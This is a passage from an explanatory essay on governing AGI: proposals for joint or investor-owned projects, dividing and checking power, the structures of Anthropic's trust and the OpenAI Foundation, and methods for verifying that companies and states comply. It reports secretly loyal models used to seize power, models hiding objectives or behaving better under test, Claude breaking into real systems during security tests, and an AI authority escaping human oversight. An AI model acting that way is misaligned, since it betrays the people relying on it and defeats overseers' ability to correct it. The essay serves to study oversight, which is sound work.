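Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that merging would concentrate power. Few people outside the project would have the skill to discover that an AI had been built with a secret loyalty to one person. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, because no competitor would sell anything similar. It could also ignore the formal checks on it once it was strong enough. For these reasons, they tentatively conclude that merging would do more harm than good.

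This conclusion differs from MacAskill's, though much of the reasoning is the same. The disagreement depends largely on how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research by itself. If progress became extremely fast, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and a project able to slow down then would be very valuable. If progress stayed moderate, regulators would have time to restrain several companies, and there would be little reason to accept the dangers of merging them. The second case looks better for freedom, but nobody can yet say which is more likely.

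One compromise is to keep the companies separate but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. That would reduce the pressure to race without creating a single owner of AGI.

### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would leave AGI development to companies and let people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. He calls this "basically the status quo" and doesn't hold the view with great confidence. The model allows for one AGI company or several. Their home government, probably the US, would still regulate them and could block unsafe products.

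Under Bostrom's proposal, the AGI companies' home government would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make the promise harder to break, the companies could put data centres in several countries and set their American ones to run only while enough foreign governments kept sending coded approval. He thinks wide ownership would also protect the companies, because politicians and rich investors who owned shares would oppose a seizure. Foreign governments that expected a share of the profits might feel less need to build AGI first.

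Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. For worldwide share ownership it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Ownership through shares would therefore be slightly less unequal, but both figures show extreme inequality, and most of the world's poor would own nothing either way.

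*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) summarises the main criticisms. One is that the US can't credibly promise to leave such a powerful company alone. Bostrom answers that investors still trust the US with enormous sums, for instance by buying its bonds. But taking over the company could give a president control of the world's most powerful technology, which defaulting on bonds would not. Wei Dai objects that the model would reward laboratory leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom replies that society doesn't currently tax people for increasing this risk, though he would accept somewhat higher taxes.

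### Control or only returns

Most shareholders would get returns but little control. In Bostrom's example, each ordinary share carries one vote and each special share carries 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the company's shares, all of them special, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Anthropic's plan for its stock-market listing also leaves public shareholders with very little power.

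Equal voting rights would help only somewhat. Many people own shares through funds, and three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. Shareholders can replace directors, but they don't decide whom an AI obeys. Forethought warns that a chief executive with AGI could start ignoring the board. A Chinese state fund with 20% of the company would collect a fifth of the dividends, but it couldn't stop the US government from using AGI against China.

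The same research points to a deeper problem with protection from expropriation. A private company is less likely than a state project to take over the world because its government can seize it, and stronger protection against seizure weakens this safeguard. Bostrom's model keeps the government's power to regulate, but a government that can shut a company down can also force it to hand over control. Fully protecting investors from the state would therefore leave the public less protected from the company.

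American politicians are already discussing public shares in AI companies. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism for this existed. A month later, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. It would give the public a little money and almost no control, and it would give the government a financial reason to be lenient with OpenAI.

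### What a joint project would need to begin

Companies own almost all advanced AI chips and employ most of the people who can train a frontier model. MacAskill proposes hiring one or more of these companies as contractors, and the founding countries would need laws to restrict the rest. Companies without a contract would fight those laws unless they received something in return, such as shares in the project or the right to sell its models. Buying out OpenAI alone would cost $850 billion at the valuation Stan reported.

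The project would also need a very large number of chips. MacAskill wants training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^28 FLOP would occupy nearly three million H100s for 100 days, which would cost about $14 billion to rent. The project could rent chips in the US at first, but its partners would need years to build data centres and power stations for their half of the chips. Until then, the US could seize the project fairly easily, so the partners would be wise to get their share before letting training begin.

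Contracting would let researchers stay with their employers and keep their salaries, but they would have to pass security checks. Many researchers at American laboratories were born in China or India, which are outside the founding group. If the project excluded these researchers, it would lose their expertise, and some of them could join a rival.

The timing of the ban is difficult too. If members banned private training before the project was ready, other countries would catch up, but if they waited, their companies would keep racing. Belfield's allied partnership would start with a pilot and absorb other projects later, which is less disruptive but lets the race continue longer. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies agree on terms before approaching the US. The other eight founders could start those talks now, and they could bargain with the Netherlands' chipmaking machines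 and South Korea's memory chips.

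## Dividing power among governments, companies and overseers

A joint project would have to settle which of its members decides what, as every regulator, treaty body and AI company must. The usual solution is to split power through checks and balances. There are about seven powers to split, and some of them are dangerous to combine.

### Seven powers and why to separate them

| Power | What its holder can do | A possible holder |
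|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Decide what developers must do and which risks are acceptable | A legislature |
| Approving | Allow a training run or a release | A licensing agency |
| Inspecting | Enter a laboratory, test its models and read its records | Outside evaluators |
| Stopping | Suspend a training run or withdraw a model | An agency or a court |
| Appointing | Choose and dismiss the people who hold the other powers | A president, with a legislature's consent |
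| Paying | Set those people's budgets | A legislature |
| Reviewing | Overturn a decision | A higher court |

An AI regulator that investigated companies, judged them and was funded by the fines would have a financial reason to find them guilty. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1927, when it overturned a conviction by the mayor of an Ohio village. The mayor also acted as judge in alcohol cases, and he was paid for a case only if he convicted the defendant. The Court ruled that a judge with a financial stake in the verdict can't be impartial.

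The powers to appoint and pay people give their holder influence over all the other powers. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays, as under the White House Accord, may be free to look anywhere and still have an incentive to find few problems.

*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that a company overseeing itself isn't governing at all, just as a licence that drivers issue to themselves isn't a licence. One of its examples is OpenAI's plan to let adults generate sexual content after an age check, which the company went ahead with despite warnings from its safety staff. But internal oversight was still useful here, because the staff identified the problem. They lacked the power to stop the plan, which is a reason to move that power outside the company rather than to dismiss all internal safety work.

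Sawaf proposes an outside system that would monitor a company's AI as it runs and evaluate what it does, with those evaluations open to inspection. This would remove the conflict of interest. But whoever ran the system could inspect, approve and stop every AI connected to it, so the operator would need checks too.

### Overseers and leaders who abuse their power

An official who can halt any laboratory could halt all but a favoured one, and an inspector who can copy a model's weights could sell them. It is therefore safer to have inspectors report what they find without the power to stop anything, and to require the official who can stop a model to give reasons based on the inspectors' report.

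The worst abuse would be a seizure of power, and at present the people ordered to carry it out can refuse. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police officers were slow to carry out their orders, which helped 190 legislators get inside and vote unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave way about six hours after his announcement, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office. If he had used machines that obeyed only him, they might have sealed the building in minutes and kept the legislators out.

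In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group take over. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that takes orders from nobody else. A company executive could secretly train models to be loyal to that executive, then sell them to the army. Or a few people could keep the most capable model to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade before anyone else had one as capable.

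Each route needs a different defence. Military AI could refuse illegal orders and answer to several offices, so that no single leader controls it. A developer could give the legislature and the courts, as well as the president, access to its best model, so that nobody monopolises it. Secret loyalties are harder to defend against because somebody has to find them. In an Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This suggests that inspectors need the kind of access the first three teams had, although a real conspirator would probably hide a loyalty better than the researchers hid the objective.

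Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, and today's models couldn't run an army. Seizing power would also be harder while several companies have models of similar ability. But a rule against AI that obeys one person has few drawbacks while armies still consist of people, and it would be much harder to impose on a leader who already commanded an AI army.

### Tools for limiting power

A veto lets a single participant block a decision. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has one, and Scher and colleagues would give one to every member of the council in their proposed treaty. A veto also protects a holder who is doing wrong. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution that condemned its invasion of Ukraine.

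Under a supermajority rule, a decision needs clearly more than half the votes. The EU's member governments pass most laws with the support of at least 55% of the countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so neither a few large countries nor many small ones can pass a law alone.

A fixed term ends someone's power on a known date. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of the Roman dictator, who received almost unlimited power in an emergency but had to give it up within six months. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. Nearly four centuries later, Sulla took the office without a time limit, and nobody in Rome was strong enough to object. Recall removes an official before the term ends, as when California's voters removed Governor Gray Davis in 2003.

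Separate funding protects an overseer from politicians who would rather cut its budget than abolish it, but the protection is weak if an opponent of the overseer can appoint its head. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the central bank, so Congress can't cut its budget in the yearly spending bills. In February 2025, however, the Bureau's new acting head asked the central bank for no money for the next quarter.

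Courts can reverse an overseer's mistakes, but often slowly. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and an EU court annulled the fine in 2022. That delay is tolerable for a fine, which a government can repay, but an AI company whose main model was off the market for thirteen years would go out of business.

Legislatures can question overseers, change their mandates and cut their powers. Some legislative checks are weaker and only require an overseer to reconsider a decision. For example, if national parliaments with a third of the available votes object to an EU bill within eight weeks, the Commission has to review the bill but may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a bill on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it but said it did so because the bill lacked support among governments.

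Outsiders often learn of abuse only from someone inside. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. A law that protects whistleblowers should therefore void such agreements as well as forbid companies from firing people who report abuse.

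Independent auditors need protection from the people they audit. The US Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, serves a single fifteen-year term, and the president can't dismiss them. An auditor of AI with a similar term could report problems without worrying about whether their contract would be renewed.

### Votes are not the same as power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. A better measure, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, counts how often a member is decisive, meaning that a winning coalition would lose without it.

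Suppose four blocs on an AI council, A, B, C and D, have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes respectively. The table lists every coalition that wins when a decision needs more than 50 votes, and shows what changes when it needs 67.

| Coalition | Votes | Decisive if more than 50 needed | Decisive if 67 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C | Coalition loses |
| A, B, C | 90 | A | A, B |
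| A, B, D | 80 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C | A, C, D |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D | Coalition loses |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | Nobody | A |

When a decision needs more than 50 votes, A is decisive five times, B and C three times each, and D once. These add up to 12, so their shares of power are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12, and B has the same power as C despite having ten more votes.

At a threshold of 67, the shares become 5/10, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10. The other three blocs have only 60 votes between them, so A now has a veto. C's share falls from a quarter to a tenth, although its votes haven't changed. The largest member gains most in this case, even though drafters often raise a threshold to protect smaller members. Drafters should calculate these shares before agreeing on a threshold.

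The count treats every coalition as equally likely, but in real politics some are more likely than others. If B and C always voted together, they would in effect be one bloc with 50 votes. At the lower threshold, the bloc's share would be 3/5, and A's would drop to 1/5, the same as D's.

### Seats for people other than governments

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, has given votes to workers and employers since 1919. Each country sends four delegates to its yearly conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and each votes independently. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments have half the votes, so even when they all agree they need the support of a third of the worker and employer delegates combined. Workers and employers can block a convention together, but neither group can alone.

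The balance of power depends heavily on who picks the delegates. A government that controls its country's unions can send a workers' delegate who votes as the government wants. In an AI body, companies could similarly fund a friendly charity and nominate it for a civil-society seat. Giving AI developers the employers' role would also let them vote on their own regulation.

The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, reserves seats for poorer countries as well. Donor governments, companies and foundations hold ten of its board's twenty votes. Developing countries hold seven of the other ten, and civil society and affected communities hold three. A decision needs two-thirds of each group of ten, so four votes in either group can block it. The three civil society and community members can therefore block a decision if one developing country member joins them.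 An AI agency could use the same rule for decisions about sharing benefits, because the countries that receive help know most about whether it works.

### What Anthropic's trust and founders can decide

Companies will hold most of the seven powers over their own AI until laws constrain them. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's founders believed that the laws and norms governing other powerful technologies did not yet constrain AI companies, so they designed a structure to commit their own company to safety. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company who are meant to balance the public's interests against the stockholders'.

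The company set out who controls what in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Here is how the five classes of shares divide power:

| Holder | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board, four of seven directors | No vote on general shareholder matters |
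| The seven co-founders (one Class F share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | Can't fill the trust's seats |
| Public shareholders and others (Class A) | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Can't outvote the founders' share |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Vote on a few specified matters | No other votes |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | A share of the profits | No vote unless the law requires one |

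Class A shareholders hold 49.9% of the votes but have no power by Banzhaf's measure, because their votes can't change the outcome, except when most of the founders can't agree on how to vote. The founders' share is then split the same way as the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their joint company.

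If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they couldn't forbid the release, because the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They could replace any of their four directors who refused to act, and those four could then outvote the other three. This power is serious but slow, and it works only if someone tells the trustees in time.

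It also needs a full board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) found in early October that one of the trust's four seats was empty and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, who included Amodei, he would have cast the deciding vote.

It is less clear whether the trust could survive a determined effort to overrule or abolish it. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under terms Anthropic had not published. The trust agreement was still secret when loops wrote. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. Needing employees' agreement is a real check on the founders, but employees also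 own shares and may like their bosses.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and can renew one another's one-year terms without limit. A yearly term is a weak check when a trustee's colleagues decide whether to renew it. The four trustees in October were a global-health executive, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

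Anthropic's financial obligations give others influence that its share classes don't show. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both without ordinary votes. But Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, have contracts that govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner points out that these rights don't show that any supplier has put pressure on Anthropic. Still, a board considering a six-month pause would have to take into account the roughly $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due within a year.

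### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Under the terms it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, it appoints the company's whole board and can remove directors. Its safety committee can also halt the release of a model. Anthropic's trust has neither of these powers.

But when those terms took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The Foundation owned a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth about $130 billion, so it would lose money if it delayed a profitable model. OpenAI's overseer has stronger powers than Anthropic's but less independence, and a company that took the risks of AGI seriously would want its overseer to have both.

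The agreement may not last. One critic told Fortune (2026) in June that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change it.

Formal powers can also fail when someone uses them. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom had valuable shares at stake, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Anthropic's trustees would face the same threat if they removed a popular chief executive. A regulator is in a stronger position because its orders still apply if the staff move to another company.

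### The price of more vetoes

Each additional veto makes abuse harder, but it also makes it harder to pass any other decision. The four blocs on the imaginary council can vote in 16 combinations, including the one in which nobody votes yes. Seven of these combinations pass a decision that needs more than 50 votes, and five pass one that needs 67. If every bloc has a veto, a decision passes only when all four vote yes, which is one combination.

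In Poland's old parliament, a single member could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws. The rule was meant to protect liberty, but it left the country too weak to resist its neighbours, which had divided it up completely by 1795.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when no decision is made. Deadlock prevents a risky training run if the developer needs permission to start it, but lets the run continue if an agency needs permission to stop it. It therefore makes sense to require broad agreement to start a run and much less to stop one.

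Making it easy to stop a developer also invites abuse, because rivals could use pauses to slow each other down. A strict limit would contain the damage. If each of five overseers could pause a developer for one week a year, they could delay it by at most five weeks a year, even if all five acted in bad faith. A longer pause would need more of them to agree.

### Whether the checks would fail together

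Dividing power works best when the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose an inspector, an auditor and a court each miss one abuse in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same abuse about one time in a thousand. If half of each one's failures come from a cause that affects all three, they all miss it about one time in twenty, and a fourth check with the same weakness would barely help.

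Rost argues that AI far more capable than its overseers would create such a shared cause. He considers an AI with limited official authority, for example to check whether countries comply with a treaty. People can legally override it and must renew its mandate regularly. He also assumes it is at least trying to do its job.

He compares this AI to a central bank. A bank may explain its decisions badly, but its head still has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace the head. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But they all depend on politicians being able to judge the bank's performance for themselves. Politicians could not follow the reasoning of an AI far more capable than they are, test its answers or know when to punish it, so all of the checks would weaken at once. The AI might even influence the statistics they used to assess it.

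Rost overstates the contrast with today. He himself describes how weak supervision, low capital requirements and the lack of anyone watching the whole system made each other worse before the 2008 financial crisis. Human checks already fail together, so very capable AI would worsen an existing problem.

One objection is that Rost takes his standards from democratic theory, which expects citizens to understand and contest decisions, so an incomprehensible AI is bound to fail them. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions rather than failing them all. This is a fair defence of the standards, but his conclusion still depends heavily on the assumption that the AI surpasses people across a broad range of the relevant tasks. A real system might be very good at finding treaty violations but poor at politics.

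Overseers can also check some work they couldn't do themselves. Finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied together can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them again to confirm the answer. If an AI reported that a warehouse contained 10,000 undeclared chips, inspectors could count them. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge the results. That would rule out many of the most important decisions, such as whether a new model is safe to release, because people might not see a bad result until it was too late.

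Rost argues that a fixed term might not avoid the problem. The term would end on a set date whether or not anyone understood the AI, but people might keep choosing to give the AI more power. Legislators who saw it perform well would give it new tasks, and in a crisis they would probably forgive it for exceeding its mandate. This is more plausible than a dramatic takeover and harder to prevent, because each step would be democratic.

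He also thinks several AI systems could check one another. This would help if they had different weaknesses, but models trained on similar data by similar methods may make the same mistakes. When they disagreed, people would still have to decide which one to trust.

Rost's argument concerns AI that holds authority itself, but a milder version applies to ordinary AI companies. If inspectors, auditors and judges all relied on a company's own model to explain what its other models were doing, one flaw in that model could mislead all of them. They should use tools from different developers and keep experts who can work without those tools. Governments can measure the problem now by planting faults in a test model, asking each overseer to look for them separately, and counting how often every overseer misses the same fault.

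## Checking that companies and governments comply

Verification lets one party confirm that another is keeping an agreement. Companies are easier to check than states. A government can order a company to open its records and prosecute it for lying, but nobody can do that to the United States or China. A state can also use its spies and soldiers to hide a project. Checks on companies therefore depend mostly on how much access the company or the law allows, while checks on states must work even when the state is trying to deceive the inspectors.

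### Four ways to check a company

The check that requires the fewest resources is a document review, in which outsiders read what a company has written about its own safety and look for gaps. They need the unredacted text, the internal material behind it and someone to answer their questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was being withheld from the public.

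Such reviews can find mistakes. In spring 2026 METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But reviewers will probably miss a problem that nobody at the company has noticed or written down.

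Outside evaluators test the model themselves, so they need access to the company's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR this access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might go rogue. The main weakness of testing is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

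Resident inspectors work inside the company for weeks or months. They need accounts on its internal systems and freedom to talk to staff. They can learn how people behave when a deadline is close, but they may come to see things the way their hosts do.

An audit compares what a company does with a written standard. The auditor needs the company's records and a standard precise enough that the company could fail it. Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that such standards are possible yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. For example, an auditor can check whether a person reads every alarm within a day, but not whether a company "takes safety seriously".

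Cotra would rather have outside investigators gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy the safety methods that work, and other scientists could judge whether the investigators were competent. This seems the right priority while nobody knows how to measure the risk. But companies could use the uncertainty to postpone standards indefinitely, and simple rules about logs and alarms don't require better science.

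### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long argument that misalignment, meaning AI with aims its developer didn't intend, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that a severe, unknown flaw affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, but readers who suspect Claude is misaligned have little reason to trust that review.

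In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so it will become less reassuring as models become more capable. They also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

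They could not confirm that the models were aligned, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The fact that those methods didn't detect one is therefore only weak evidence that the risk was low.

### What deeper access adds

By the time the review appeared, METR had much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the team's six members had access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

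METR used this kind of access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study lasted eleven weeks and involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

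The private documents also qualified Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic added that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

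The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The lightweight review, which went into far less depth, lost nothing to redaction. One would expect this difference, because inspectors who see more secrets have more that they can't publish.

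Critics also question whether METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

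Gyges is right about authority, because an inspector who is there only by invitation can't insist on staying. A law should therefore guarantee access. The complaint about social ties is weaker evidence of a problem, since METR has repeatedly published findings unflattering to Anthropic. Still, a friendly evaluator could publish mild criticism and withhold the worst findings, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

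Outside review can help even before the reviewers start work. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that their first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

### How much two checks catch

Suppose a document review and an inspection each catch 30% of violations, and that a violation missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other. Each misses 70%, so 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of violations escape both, and the two together catch 51%. In the racing game, this would lower the penalty needed to make pacing worthwhile from about 3.3 to just under 2.

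The improvement is smaller if the checks share a blind spot. Suppose neither check can find the 40% of violations at sites unknown to the inspectors, but each catches half of the rest. Each check still catches 30% of all violations. Together they catch three-quarters of the remaining 60%, or 45% of all violations. Adding a different kind of check, such as interviews, is therefore better than repeating the same inspection more often.

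### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 sites, five of which are breaking it, and a test detects 90% of violators but wrongly flags 2% of honest sites. On average, the test would flag about 20 honest sites and four or five violators.

| | Sites | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 5 | 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 |
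| Honest sites | 995 | 995 × 0.02 = 19.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 24.4 |

Only 4.5 of the 24.4 alarms, or about 18%, are real. A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would punish about four innocent sites for each guilty one. Inspectors should instead respond to an alarm by checking the site again with a different method. If a second, independent test had the same accuracy, about 91% of the sites that failed both would be real violators. But because each test misses some violators, requiring both would lower the share caught from 90% to 81%.

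Anthropic used this kind of two-stage process to search for further break-ins. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million (roughly 2%) with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Using the internet is usually harmless, so being picked out did not imply wrongdoing, but 9.2 million transcripts were far too many for people to read. The second stage had an obvious weakness, since Claude was reviewing other Claude models.

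### Checking a government

Two surveys assess ways to check that states comply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the US and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a deal. Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. The table combines the surveys' judgements with each method's general weaknesses.

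| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Could start now with chipmakers' help | Smuggling, and chips sold before registration began |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are present | Ready, if the host allows access | Reveals little about what the chips are doing |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Needs more secure chips | Tampering |
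| Power and network records | Whether a site is probably training AI | Ready at cooperative sites | Little testing against deliberate disguise |
| Re-running logged jobs | Whether a site's log is honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Exposes secrets without one |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train one large model together | Needs small changes to existing technology | Needs continuous physical monitoring |
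| Meters inside chips | How many operations a chip has done | Needs years of development | Tampering, and older chips without meters |
| Intelligence gathering | Large undeclared sites | In use for other purposes | Small sites are hard to find |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything that staff know | Ready | Staff may fear punishment |

Scher and Thiergart, like Belfield, would track chips from the factory. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because one training run can be split across several ordinary-looking sites. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

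Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its answers to their signals. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server and can't be in Beijing.

Finding out what chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a log like the one Dean and Larsen propose, and use it to show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, so the site would have to account for over 90% of its total. Unexplained hours could also accumulate over several months. If 1% were unexplained every month,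 there would be enough for the run in just under ten months. At 6%, Dean and Larsen's figure for a determined cheat, it would take about seven weeks.

Inspectors could test the log by re-running a random sample of jobs. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 100 would include at least one false entry 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so 95% of the time. The inspectors would need to see the code and data, so Scher and Thiergart want the re-runs done in a data centre that both sides trust.

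Other methods reveal less of the code. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions, but the groups could not be combined efficiently for a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but would not need to examine the software.

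Intelligence agencies can look for sites that a government has not declared. Infrared images taken from above can reveal the heat of a large data centre. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment that each used to monitor the other's missiles, and an AI agreement could include a similar promise. But as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous training, the sites will give off less heat and be harder to detect.

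People know things that cameras can't show, such as why a company bought a certain set of chips. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims. Both methods work only if people can talk safely. In January 2003, UN inspectors asked Iraqi scientists for private interviews, but the scientists wanted an Iraqi official present. An AI agreement could offer witnesses and their families a home abroad.

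Ansari finds that the methods treaties need most, such as meters inside chips, are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because on-site inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Each view can be right for a different kind of agreement. Inspectors with cameras could soon confirm that a data centre had switched off its chips, but could not yet reliably confirm that one in use was running only permitted jobs. A temporary shutdown would therefore be easier to verify than a permanent system of limits, although governments would find it much harder to accept.

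### Inspection and secrecy

Access is also the hardest thing to negotiate. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals need enough inspection to be sure the other side is complying, but not so much that it endangers the country being inspected. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they won't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

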